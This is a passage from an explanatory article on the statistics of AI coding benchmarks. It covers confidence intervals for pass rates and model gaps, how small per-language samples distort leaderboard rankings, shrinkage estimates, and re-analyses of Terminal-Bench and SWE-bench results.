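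The bootstrap can only reuse results the model produced. If the model passes all seven attempts, every new sample also has seven passes and the interval has zero width. With 20 passes in 21 attempts, the interval can't exceed 100%, but its lower limit is 86%, the same as the usual interval's. Anglin suggests adding at least one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling.

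### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates, spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), for a total of 80,000. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

At 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 87% at 30 tasks, 77% at 10 and 50% at 3. Coverage falls because the usual interval has zero width when a data set is all passes or all failures, so it misses the true rate. With true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, every number of passes from 0 to n is equally likely, so 2/(n + 1) of data sets are of this kind, which is half of them at 3 tasks. The bootstrap also fell well short of its target on small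 data sets. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval stayed close to their targets at every size, and the exact interval was too wide.

The Bayesian method had an advantage in this test because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried true rates concentrated around 50%, 17% and 83%. In those tests, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small data sets, which is a safer error than being too narrow, and they improved quickly as the data sets grew.

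*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a broader comparison. One part simulated twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them at most 10% or at least 90%. Another part drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the score on the full set as the true score. The Jeffreys interval in the table is Bayesian, with a prior that gives slightly more weight to rates near 0 and 100%.

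| Coverage of 95% intervals | 15 tasks, simulated | 30 | 50 | 100 | 15 tasks, real results | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 85% | 95% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 86% | 95% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Jeffreys | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

Wang accepts Bowyer and colleagues' findings but argues that with 100 questions the errors are significant only at the far ends of the distribution. The two views are compatible. The usual interval lost 2.5 points of coverage at 100 tasks, and about three-quarters of that loss came from data sets in which every task passed or every task failed. If a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, the usual interval is 40.2% to 59.8% and Wilson's is 40.4% to 59.6%. If it passes 98, the usual interval is 95.3% to 100.7% and Wilson's is 93.0% to 99.4%.

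Arawjo's results fit this explanation. At 100 tasks, the usual interval did well on the real results and fell short in the simulations with many extreme pass rates. But Wang's argument doesn't extend to categories with 7 or 20 tasks, where the usual interval did badly even on real results. Arawjo's software, evalstats, doesn't report any statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

### Several attempts at each task

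The formulas above assume independent results, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Bowyer and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated groups of related questions, each group with its own pass rate. Wilson's interval and the exact interval both contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level. Intervals using Miller's correction for clusters had the same problem when the data sets were small.

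Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached its target at every sample size. The method makes 10,000 guesses at the overall pass rate and at how much pass rates vary between groups. It weights each guess by how well that guess predicts the observed results, then uses the middle 95% of the weighted guesses for the overall pass rate as the interval. For repeated attempts, each task would be a group.

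A rougher method is to put the effective sample size into Wilson's formula. Anglin found that such intervals are accurate only if the multiplier of 1.96 is also increased to allow for the small number of clusters, which here are tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 58 of 63 attempts on the Rails benchmark's 21 tasks, so the multiplier rises to about 2.09. If Zhou and colleagues' median correlation holds there, the 63 attempts are equivalent to about 25 independent ones. Together, the two changes widen the interval from 83–97% to 74–98%.

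The bootstrap can also handle repeated attempts if it resamples whole tasks and keeps all the attempts at each, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The job site Indeed recommends this method and found coverage of about 95% in simulations with five attempts at each of 100 to 400 inputs. The simulated model was 70% accurate, though, so the simulations did not cover scores near 0% or 100%, where the bootstrap works poorly.

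Resampling only the attempts is a much worse mistake. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of agents that operate a computer and found that intervals made this way had 17% coverage for the overall score, because they left out the uncertainty about which situations an agent would face. Coverage reached 95% only when the bootstrap also resampled the scenarios and their configurations.

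### Intervals for the gap between two models

Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models whose passes and failures on the same tasks were correlated. All the non-Bayesian methods they tried had too little coverage on small data sets, so they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both pass rates and the correlation between them. Arawjo tested that method against an older formula by Bonett and Price, which Bowyer and colleagues had not included. In the worst simulated case, the Bayesian method had 89.0% coverage and the older formula had 91.7%. Both methods produced intervals that were a little too wide on average.

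Bonett and Price's formula needs only the number of tasks that each model alone passed. Call these b and c, and let u = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and v = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The interval for the gap is

u − v ± 1.96 √[(u + v − (u − v)²)/(n + 2)]

Suppose one model passes 20 of 21 tasks and another passes 17, with four tasks that only the first passed and one that only the second passed. The measured gap is 14 points, and the interval runs from −9 to +35 points.

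### What overlapping intervals mean

Two models can differ clearly even if their confidence intervals overlap. Many readers assume that overlap means a tie, and Scale AI's leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro uses it to assign shared ranks.

If two models are tested on separate tasks and their 95% intervals have equal width and just touch, the gap between the scores is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors of a single score. The standard error of the gap is √2 times that of a single score, so the gap is 2.77 of its own standard errors. If the models were equally good, a gap that large would occur only about 0.6% of the time, as Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. The intervals can therefore overlap by more than a quarter of their length while the difference is still significant at the 5% level.

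The separate intervals are even less informative when both models work on the same tasks. Suppose model A passes 80 of 100 tasks and model B passes 70. Their Wilson intervals, 71–87% and 60–78%, overlap widely. The table shows two sets of task results that would produce these scores.

| Tasks only A passed | Tasks only B passed | Chance of a split this uneven if the models are equal | 95% interval for the gap |
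|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3% | 2 to 17 points |
| 25 | 15 | 15% | −3 to 22 points |

In the first case, A is clearly better. In the second, the results show neither that one model is better nor that the two are equal, since a gap of 20 points is still plausible. To show that two models are practically equal, the whole interval for the gap has to fit inside a margin small enough to ignore, such as 2 points either way. A few dozen tasks rarely produce an interval that narrow.

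Error bars can also make a gap between two models look more certain than it is. Arawjo points out that AI companies often draw bars that extend one standard error each way, which contain the true value only about 68% of the time. If two such bars of equal length just touch, the gap between the scores is 1.41 times the standard error of the difference. Two equally good models tested on separate tasks would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

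### Why one error bar per model isn't enough

Wang shows that, in general, no choice of bar lengths can make two models' bars fail to overlap exactly when their difference is significant, because the error in a paired comparison depends on both models. Suppose a table lists two similar models from each of two companies. A 3-point gap is significant between models from the same company, but models from different companies need a 9-point gap because they tend to fail different tasks. The half-lengths of each company's two bars must then add up to 3 points, so all four add up to 6. But the half-lengths of any two bars from different companies must add up to 9, so all four must add up to 18.

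Wang's rule of thumb gives one typical figure for the whole benchmark. This figure is a fair guide when each model makes one attempt per task, but it is less reliable once repeated attempts have averaged away most of the run-to-run error, because the remaining error depends more on which two models are being compared.

Comparing many models in one table also creates many chances for a false positive. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and if all twelve were equally good, about three pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. For small benchmarks, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which widens every interval so that all 66 contain the true difference at least 95% of the time. A gap then has to be about 3.4 standard errors to be significant, instead of 1.96. Readers need this correction if they pick the most striking gap from the table, but not if they chose the two models before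 seeing the results. Confidence intervals for ranks also address this problem.

Benchmarks with graded scores need a different formula, because the Wilson and exact intervals only work for pass/fail results. For scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends converting the average to log-odds, log(p̂/(1 − p̂)), calculating an interval on that scale and converting its limits back, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1. In the simulations, this method had 95% coverage, compared with 91% for the bootstrap.

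| Data | Interval to use |
|---|---|
| One model, one pass/fail attempt per task | Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior |
| The same, when coverage must be at least 95% | Exact |
| The same, with 100 or more tasks and a middling score | The usual interval is also fine |
| Several attempts per task, few tasks | Bayesian model with each task as a group |
| Several attempts per task, 100 or more tasks, middling score | Cluster bootstrap that resamples whole tasks |
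| Two models on the same pass/fail tasks | Bonett and Price's interval for the gap |
| Two models on different tasks, or with only total scores known | Bayesian interval for the gap |
| Graded scores from 0 to 1 | Interval calculated on the log-odds scale |
| Every pair in a leaderboard | Interval for each gap, with the Šidák correction |

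## How few submissions per category distort rankings

In a May 2026 Hacker News thread, *If AI writes your code, why use Python?*, a commenter linked to a leaderboard from Gert Labs, which has language models write programs that compete in games. Visitors can filter the results by programming language. A reader called phillc73 used the filter to compare GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models at the time, with Mistral Medium 3.5, which the leaderboard's operator had just said "does not perform well". Mistral's model was ahead in Java and C++, the two were close in Rust, and GPT-5.5 won easily in Go, JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. The reader concluded that the best model seems to depend on the language.

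The operator, who posts as gertlabs, doubted Mistral's lead over GPT-5.5, replying that every extra filter leaves a smaller sample and that GPT-5.5 had probably produced a few weak programs by chance. The operator gave no counts but said that the models closest to the frontier get the most attempts first. If so, GPT-5.5 probably had more attempts per category than Mistral's model, and a few lucky programs from Mistral's model would explain the result at least as well as a few unlucky ones from GPT-5.5. Another reader filtered the table to Python and found Qwen3.6 27B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, in first place, which the reader called "well, unlikely".

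### The smallest cells crowd both ends of a ranking

Abraham de Moivre published the square-root rule for standard errors in 1730. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) is named after the rule because people who don't know it keep inventing causes for patterns that come from sample size. They might, for example, credit clean air and fresh food for low kidney cancer rates in rural counties. The American counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural, in the Midwest, South and West, but so are the counties with the highest rates, which are often next door. Both groups have few inhabitants. In a county of 100 people, a single death moves the rate from one of the lowest in the country to one of the highest.

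Wainer and a colleague found the same pattern in fifth-grade reading scores at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3%, about four times as many as expected if size made no difference, but nine of the 50 worst were also among the smallest. Wainer estimates that donors spent more than a billion dollars breaking up large schools because they took the number of small schools at the top as evidence that small schools are better. Among eleventh-graders, larger schools did better on average, even though small ones were still over-represented at the top.

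When a leaderboard is filtered to one category, the models with the fewest attempts tend to fill the top and bottom ranks. Suppose twenty models all have a true pass rate of 60% in Java, but ten have made 10 attempts each and the other ten have made 160. The standard errors of their measured pass rates are 15.5 and 3.9 percentage points, respectively. There is an 84% chance that at least one model with 10 attempts scores 80% or more, and the same chance that at least one scores 40% or less. The models with 160 attempts mostly score between 52% and 68%.

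Statisticians debated the reliability of rankings for schools, hospitals and clinics long before anyone ranked language models. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) described the problems with comparing public institutions by their results in *League Tables and Their Limitations*. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance" and warned that small institutions can get undeserved credit or blame.

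### How often a weaker model wins somewhere

Suppose model A has made so many attempts that its 70% pass rate in each of seven languages is practically exact. Model B has a true pass rate of 60% in all seven, but has attempted only ten tasks in each. B needs at least eight passes to score above A in a given language, and the chance of that is

C(10, 8) × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + C(10, 9) × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ = 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.167

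or about 17%. The chance that B scores above A in at least one of the seven languages is 1 − 0.833⁷, or 72%. About one time in three, B wins two or more, as Mistral's model did. Gert Labs ranks programs by percentile and not by pass rate, and the sizes of its cells are unknown, so this can't prove that luck put Mistral's model ahead. It does show how little luck that would take.

| B's attempts per language | Chance that B beats A in a given language | In at least one of seven |
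|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 72% |
| 30 | 9% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 32% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 140 | 0.6% | 4% |

If A also has only ten attempts per language, B's chance of beating it rises to 24% in a given language and 85% in at least one. Uneven counts determine which models rank unexpectedly, but unexpected rankings are more common when both models have few attempts.

Ten attempts per cell is not unusually low. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark, updated in September 2026, that runs each model five times on each of 34 very long tasks in five categories. Each cell therefore has about seven tasks and 35 attempts. At the median correlation that Zhou and colleagues found between attempts at the same task, 35 attempts are equivalent to about nine independent ones. This comparison is rough because FrontierSWE grades tasks from 0 to 100%.

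Gert Labs draws on hundreds of types of game, which helps the overall score because no single game counts for much. But if two models each play ten Java games picked at random from several hundred, they will usually have none in common. Their Java scores then come from different tasks, which makes the comparison less precise than if both had played the same games.

The number of filters matters as much as the size of the cells. With ten models like B on the leaderboard, there are 70 cells where one of them could beat A, and about twelve will show a false win. Gert Labs also separates one-shot programs from agentic ones, where the model can test and revise its code, and counts both in the final score, so seven languages make fourteen lists. Readers tend to comment on the cells that look surprising. The reader who noticed Mistral's model had a reason to check that pair, having just asked for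 the model to be added to the site, but seven languages still gave the model seven chances to show a false win.

In this example, a model exactly as good as A has a 2.8% chance of passing all ten attempts in any one language, and an 18% chance of doing so in at least one of the seven languages. Someone who planned in advance to look only at Java could therefore take a perfect score there fairly seriously, but someone who found it by clicking through the filters should not.

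### When failed attempts drop out of the average

Gert Labs publishes two figures for each model and language. The success rate is the share of programs that compiled and played the game without breaking the rules or exceeding the limits of the test environment. The average percentile shows how well those programs did against rival entries. In one-shot Python, Qwen3.6 27B had a success rate of about 25% and an average percentile of almost 100%.

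Three-quarters of the model's attempts failed and had no effect on its percentile, which averages only the successful ones. If it made 20 attempts, the percentile was an average of five, which may have come from the easier games. Suppose one model's programs fail in 15 of 20 games and reach the 95th percentile in the other five. A second model matches it in those five games and reaches the 70th percentile in the other 15. The first model's average is 95 and the second's is 76, although the second is at least as good in every game. More attempts would make both averages more precise but would not correct the order.

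The operator's combined score penalizes failures because it includes the success rate. The percentile chart doesn't, and it may also mislead people about the languages. Fulafel, another commenter, pointed out that Python came out well ahead of Rust and Java on success rate but well behind them on percentile. The operator had used the site's data to argue that language models reason much worse in Python than in other common languages. Another possible explanation is that a strict compiler rejects many bad Rust programs before they can play, while bad Python programs run, lose and lower Python's average. The published percentiles aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

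DuelLab, the game-playing benchmark described earlier, has a similar gap. According to the May 2026 version of DuelLab's *Methodology*, long stalemates count as draws, but matches that end in any other kind of fault don't affect the Elo ratings. The overall score averages over all the games in which a model has played at least one match, so a model that has played only two of the games can be ranked alongside one that has played all of them.

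### Luck, memorized tasks and real specialization

Some readers in the thread accepted Qwen's first place and called it a very strong model, while another suspected memorization. That reader said the Qwen3.6 models write nearly the same polished program every time they are asked for the classic game Snake, and that a low success rate with a near-perfect percentile would fit a model that is extremely good at a few familiar tasks. If the reader is right, the sample is even smaller than it looks, because five copies of one memorized program provide about as much information as a single observation.

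Mistral's model could also be better at Java for a good reason, such as more Java in its training data. Statisticians call this a model-by-language interaction: the gap between two models really does change from one language to another. Without an interaction, the log-odds of passing are simply the sum of a model's general ability and a language's general difficulty:

log(p/(1 − p)) = model effect + language effect

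An interaction adds a term for each combination of model and language, and the test is whether those terms are larger than chance would make them. For two models, there is a simple version. Let d be the gap between them in one language, s the standard error of that gap, and d̄ the average gap over all the languages, with more weight for the precise ones. Then calculate

Q = Σ (d − d̄)²/s²

over the languages. If the true gap is the same everywhere, Q for seven languages averages about 6 and exceeds 12.6 only 5% of the time. The approximation is poor for cells as small as ten attempts, where fitting the log-odds model directly is safer.

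It is better to ask whether a model's scores vary across languages more than chance would predict than whether Mistral's model beat GPT-5.5 in Java. The first question uses all seven languages, so nobody has to pick the most interesting one. With ten attempts per language, a model with a true success rate of 60% in every language will typically score about 42 points higher in its best language than in its worst through luck alone.

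The test has little power when cells contain few attempts. Suppose B's true pass rates do vary between languages, with a standard deviation of 11 points, while A's stay at 70%. With ten attempts per language, the test detects this only about 20% of the time. With 100, it does so about 90% of the time. A result that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a specialty. Readers need the number of attempts in each cell to run the test, which is a good reason for leaderboards to print it.

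If Q is large, luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but memorization and skill are both still possible. Telling them apart requires enough new tasks that are too recent to be in the training data. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help, because a memorized solution would pass again.

### The same problems in twelve languages

A benchmark can avoid many of these problems by setting identical tasks in every language. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) adapted the Python problems in LiveCodeBench, which collects new tasks from programming contests, to work in twelve languages. Every program reads its input as plain text and prints its answer, so the same hidden tests work for all twelve. They ran 24 open models ten times on each problem in each language. For the main results, they used only problems published from February 2025 onwards, because scores on older problems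 were higher and dropped in steps around the models' training cutoffs.

Two of the best models in *Multi-LCB* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, each beat the other in six of the twelve languages. An appendix repeats the test at a higher temperature, and in each language the model that was ahead stayed ahead. The table shows the gaps for seven of the languages.

| Language | GPT-OSS-120B's lead at temperature 0.2 | At temperature 0.6 |
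|---|---|---|
| Rust | +22.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Ruby | +20.8 | +20.7 |
| Go | +13.2 | +12.2 |
| Kotlin | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| PHP | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| Python | −2.9 | −4.1 |
| C# | −9.2 | −6.0 |

A model's score in one language typically varied by two to four points between runs, so the average of ten runs has a run-to-run standard error of about one point. At the lower temperature, Q for this pair is about 850, compared with about 11 expected by chance. This calculation leaves out task-sampling error, but even if every standard error were four times as large, Q would be 53, still far above the 5% threshold of 19.7. These two models clearly have different strengths. The gaps in Kotlin, PHP and Python are less certain because they are only a few points in either direction and could easily change with a new set of problems.

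Some models specialize much more. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B ranked fourth of 24 in Python with 64.4%, but 18th across all twelve languages with an average of 22.7%. It scored only 2.8% in Rust, so its Python rank was a very poor guide to its Rust performance, even allowing for the small sample in each language.

Even a real interaction may not reflect a difference in programming skill. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript, and both scores hardly changed between runs. TypeScript is JavaScript with added type annotations, so a model that can solve a problem in one should have little trouble in the other. Ivanova and colleagues warn that models may fail because they mishandle the input or output format. That seems the more likely explanation here, and such failures would matter less to a programmer whose work doesn't involve reading contest problems from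 standard input.

Even in large categories, a clear ranking can depend on the measure. In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to write tests for 3,642 functions from real projects in five languages, with 646 to 931 functions per language. In PHP, 26.9% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's tests passed, against 10.1% for GPT-5.2. In Ruby the order was reversed, with 6.4% for Claude and 25.8% for GPT-5.2. Each gap is at least eight standard errors if the functions are independent. They are not fully independent, because each language's functions come from only six to ten projects, but the gaps are large enough to remain clear even with considerable clustering. However, GPT-5.2's Ruby tests covered 7.8% of the lines in the functions they were meant to check, while Claude's covered 14.3%, so which model is better at testing Ruby code depends on whether passing or thoroughness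 matters more.

*XREPOTEST* uses different functions in each language, so it can compare two models in PHP but can't show that PHP is easier than Rust. The same caution applies to Elixir's high scores in a study by the Chinese company Tencent, which Dashbit cites in *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems, ahead of 74.9% in C# and 72.5% in Kotlin. In total, 97.5% of the Elixir problems were solved by at least one of the 30 or so models, the highest share for any of the 20 languages. Dashbit, whose founder created Elixir, looks for reasons in the language's design. But Tencent's researchers had filtered out easy problems by discarding those that a small model could solve, and they noted that this model was weak in rarer languages. More easy problems probably remained in those languages, which include Elixir.

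Benchmarks disagree about which programming languages suit AI, even when they average over many models and so have large samples. In *Multi-LCB*, Python had the highest average pass rate, 48%, followed by Java and C++ at about 44%, while Scala was below 29%. Gert Labs found Python weaker than most. Luu found that the order can change with the effort level. Dynamic languages, such as Python and Ruby, clustered ahead of static ones in one comparison, but at "ultra" effort the results were mixed and a couple of static languages did best. So even with a large sample, a claim about a language needs to include the tasks, the measure and the effort level.

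### Minimum counts, labels and shared ranks

The simplest remedy for small cells is to hide them, and a leaderboard might do this for any combination of model and language with fewer than 30 attempts. In the example of models A and B, that cutoff would still leave a 50% chance that B beats A in at least one language. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 140 attempts per language, or fewer if the true gap is larger than ten points, so a minimum that suits one comparison can be far too low for another.

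Rankings can be unstable even when the smallest samples are excluded. *In Vitro fertilization (IVF) treatments in Maccabi Healthcare Services 2007-2014*, a study of patients of an Israeli health insurer, compares only clinics with at least 100 treatments in a year, to avoid unreliable figures. One clinic with between 170 and 189 treatments a year had the third-highest birth rate of eleven clinics in 2011, at 21.8%, and the lowest of twelve in 2013, at 11.4%. The rate at a clinic with nearly 2,000 treatments a year stayed between 18.7% and 19.8%. Part of the small clinic's fall may be real, but a patient who chose it from the 2011 table had little reason to expect the 21.8% rate to last.

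A label keeps the result visible while warning readers that it is uncertain. In March 2026, DuelLab's *Methodology* sorted entries into "under_tested", "provisional" and "stable" by the number of games played and the remaining uncertainty, and overnight runs added matches for entries that had too few. But extra matches only improve the estimate of how good the existing programs are, so a label based on the number of separately written programs would be more useful to someone choosing a model.

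DuelLab later began subtracting the uncertainty from each rating before ranking the entries. A barely tested program then can't reach the top through a few lucky wins, but a good newcomer starts near the bottom. The same method would rank models' pass rates by the lower end of their confidence intervals. With Wilson's interval, a model with eight passes in ten attempts would count as 49%, well below one with 700 passes in 1,000. That order is sensible for someone who mainly wants to avoid a bad choice, but it doesn't estimate which model is better.

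Leaderboards can also let models share a rank, as aistupidlevel.info does by putting an equals sign before a rank to mark a statistical tie. Working down the list, the site gives each model the same rank as the group above if its gap to that group's top model is no more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference. Comparing each model with the group's leader prevents a long chain of small gaps from turning the whole table into one tie. But a small sample makes a tie easier to get. A model with five passes in ten attempts could share first place with a leader measured precisely at 80%. The equals sign means only that the data can't separate the two models, so readers still need the number of attempts to see how well each has been tested.

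### Shrinking a score towards the model's average

All these methods treat each cell separately. But if B has passed 60% of its tasks in other languages, that is useful evidence about how well it will do in Java. Shrinkage uses this evidence by moving a small cell's score towards the model's overall rate. Wainer includes an early version, Kelley's equation, among the dangerous equations. It puts the best estimate of a true value between the observed value and the average of its group.

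For pass rates, the calculation adds imaginary attempts to the real ones. If a model has k passes in n attempts, its overall rate is μ, and the prior is worth m attempts, then

shrunken rate = (k + mμ)/(n + m)

Suppose model B passes eight of ten attempts. Shrinking its score toward an overall rate of 60%, with a prior worth 20 attempts, gives (8 + 12)/30, or 67%. B then no longer ranks ahead of model A, as it did with its raw score of 80%. If B had passed 160 of 200 attempts, also 80%, the same prior would lower its score only to 78%, because 200 attempts provide far more evidence than ten.

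In the seven-language example, nine passes out of ten now only tie B with A's 70%, so B needs all ten to win. The chance that B wins in at least one language falls from 72% to about 4%. In practice, the improvement would be somewhat smaller, because B's overall rate is also an estimate, based on 70 attempts.

Choosing m means deciding how much a model's true rate varies between languages. If the standard deviation of those true rates is τ, a suitable value is

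m = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1

A prior worth 20 attempts at 60% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the true rates vary by only 5 points, the prior is worth 95 attempts, and eight passes in ten give an estimate of 62%. Leaderboard maintainers can estimate this spread, τ, by subtracting the variation expected from chance from the observed variation between a model's language scores. They should also allow for some languages being harder for every model, so B's Scala score should move towards the rate predicted by B's general ability and Scala's general difficulty rather than towards 60%.

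Statisticians usually fit all of this at once in a mixed (or multilevel) model. Goldstein (2014) reviews how these models work in comparisons of schools. NIST notes that mixed models for language model benchmarks need more assumptions than a simple average but can give more precise estimates. The most important assumption is that the languages are similar enough for results in one to help estimate results in the others.

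*Multi-LCB* shows that a single prior can fit some models badly. DeepSeek-R1-0528's scores across programming languages had a standard deviation of only 3.8 points around an average of 63%, which suggests a prior worth about 160 attempts. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's scores had a standard deviation of 18.5 points around an average of 23%, which suggests a prior worth about four attempts. A leaderboard that used the same m for both models would shrink DeepSeek's scores too little or Nemotron's far too much.

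Shrinkage hides specialists until they have been tested thoroughly. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 90% in one language and its overall rate is 60%. After ten attempts in that language, a prior worth 20 attempts at the overall rate gives an average estimate of 70%, so the model's real lead of 20 points over model A, also estimated at 70%, disappears. The specialist would rank ahead only if it passed all ten tasks, which happens 35% of the time. Shrinkage also hides weaknesses. If Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with an average of 25%, passed one of ten JavaScript tasks, the same prior would give an estimate of 20%, although its actual JavaScript rate on that benchmark was about 6%. People who work in rarer languages are affected most, because those languages usually have the fewest attempts and so their estimates move furthest towards an average that mostly reflects other languages.

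A shrunken score also doesn't show how many attempts it is based on. Two models might both score 67%, one after ten attempts and the other after a thousand. A leaderboard that uses shrinkage should print the raw passes and attempts beside the estimate, with an interval, so that a Java programmer can see how much of the score comes from Java results.

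## Re-analyses of published leaderboards

Some benchmarks publish the result of every attempt, so outsiders can calculate the margins of error that the tables leave out. A 2026 re-analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version with 89 command-line tasks, used 52,104 public attempts by 26 entries, each a combination of a model and a harness. Scores were too close to tell apart in 24 of the 25 pairs of adjacent entries in the ranking, but in only 23% of all 325 possible pairs.

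### Counting tasks instead of attempts

The analyst chose the methods before looking at the results. For each pair of entries, the analyst applied the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks, to the difference between the two pass rates.

Attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8, so treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide. The entries from fifth to 13th place scored between 67% and 62%, a range of about four and a half tasks. Changing a model's harness often moved its score by more than that.

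With 325 pairs, tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 16 false positives if all the entries were equally good. The analyst used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false positives among the pairs that the tests call different. It starts from the p-value of each pair, the chance of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the two entries were equal. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one, number k in the list, for which

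p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/325

That pair and all the pairs before it count as different. The threshold rises from 0.00015 for the first p-value to 0.038 for the 250th. About 250 pairs passed, and on average no more than about 12 of those should be false positives. The Šidák correction would have let fewer pairs through, because it limits the chance of even one false positive. The looser rule is reasonable for a survey of a whole table, but it gives weaker support to a claim about one pair picked from it.

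### Why "not distinguishable" isn't "equivalent"

The re-analysis describes the remaining 23% of pairs as "statistically equivalent", but its tests don't show that. On 89 tasks with several attempts each, the standard error of the gap between two entries is plausibly around 4 points. Showing that they are within 2 points of each other would require a standard error of about 1 point, even if the measured gap were zero. That would take 16 times as many tasks, or about 1,400.

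Calling such pairs equivalent also leads to contradictions. Suppose entry A leads B by 5 points and B leads C by 5, again with a standard error of 4. Neither gap is significant, so A would be equivalent to B and B to C. But A leads C by 10 points, which is 2.5 standard errors, so A and C differ significantly. *What Comes Next?* (2026), which tests systems that continue stories in several media, compares 496 pairs and for this reason does not turn chains of non-significant gaps into tied groups.

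A p-value just under 0.05 isn't much better evidence than one just over it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran four tests on seven close pairs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which is not specific to coding. For six of the pairs, none of the tests found a significant difference. For the seventh, one standard test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so whether the leader's advantage was significant at the 5% level depended on which test the analyst chose.

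### How far the luckiest of many models rises

Naming the best of many models is harder than comparing two. Suppose N models have the same true pass rate and independent, bell-shaped errors. The chance that all N scores are less than x standard errors above the true rate is

Φ(x)ᴺ

where Φ(x) is the chance for a single model. For ten models, this equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, which makes x about 1.5. So half the time, the luckiest of ten equal models scores more than 1.5 standard errors above its true rate. The average is 1.54.

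When models attempt the same tasks, some of the random error in their scores is common to all of them and doesn't affect their ranking. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of r, the random error that does affect the ranking is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the scores were independent. The table assumes 100 tasks and a true pass rate of 50%, so the standard error of each score is 5 points.

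| Equal models | Average rise of the top score | On separate tasks | On the same tasks, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| 26 | 1.98 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 8.9 |

The best model often loses first place to a weaker one that scores higher by chance. Suppose one model's true pass rate is 55%, every rival's is 50%, and each attempts its own 100 tasks. Ignoring ties, the better model beats a single rival about 76% of the time. It comes first about 34% of the time against nine rivals and about 19% against 25, because each additional rival is another model that could outscore it by chance.

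### The winning score on SWE-bench Verified

On real leaderboards, most entries are clearly worse than the leader, so the effect is smaller. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for SWE-bench Verified, using a February 2026 snapshot with 173 entries and 500 tasks. Two entries, both built on Claude 4.5 Opus, shared first place with 79.2%. The paper estimates that the top score is 0.9 points too high on average, or 1.1 to 1.2 points with other resampling schemes. If all 173 entries were equally good and their errors independent, it would be nearly 5 points too high.

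The method simulates the selection of a winner. A program draws 268 of the 500 tasks with replacement and ranks all 173 entries on that sample. It then takes the sample's top entry and subtracts its full-benchmark score from its sample score. The difference is the part of the winning score due to a lucky draw. The program averages this difference over 5,000 draws and multiplies the average by √(268/500), because luck has a larger effect on 268 tasks than on 500.

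An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. That works badly for near-ties because the measured gap between two similar entries is partly luck, and the bootstrap would treat the whole gap as real. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so nearly tied entries swap ranks about as often as equal entries should.

An inflation of 0.9 points is about the size of a typical increase in the top score on SWE-bench Verified. That score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

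Xu and colleagues applied the method to six coding benchmarks and eight general ones. The table shows all the coding benchmarks and three of the general ones.

| Benchmark | Kind | Tasks | Entries | Estimated inflation of the top score | Entries in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | coding | 500 | 173 | 0.9 points | 13 |
| SWE-bench, bash only | coding | 500 | 41 | 1.1 | 6 |
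| SWE-bench Multimodal | coding | 510 | 12 | 0.6 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | coding | 300 | 14 | 1.5 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | coding | 395 | 14 | 0.9 | 4 |
| LiveBench Coding | coding | 128 | 81 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Tau2 Airline | general | 50 | 7 | 3.1 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | general | 50 | 81 | 3.9 | 19 |
| WildBench | general | 988 | 63 | 0.1 | 2 |
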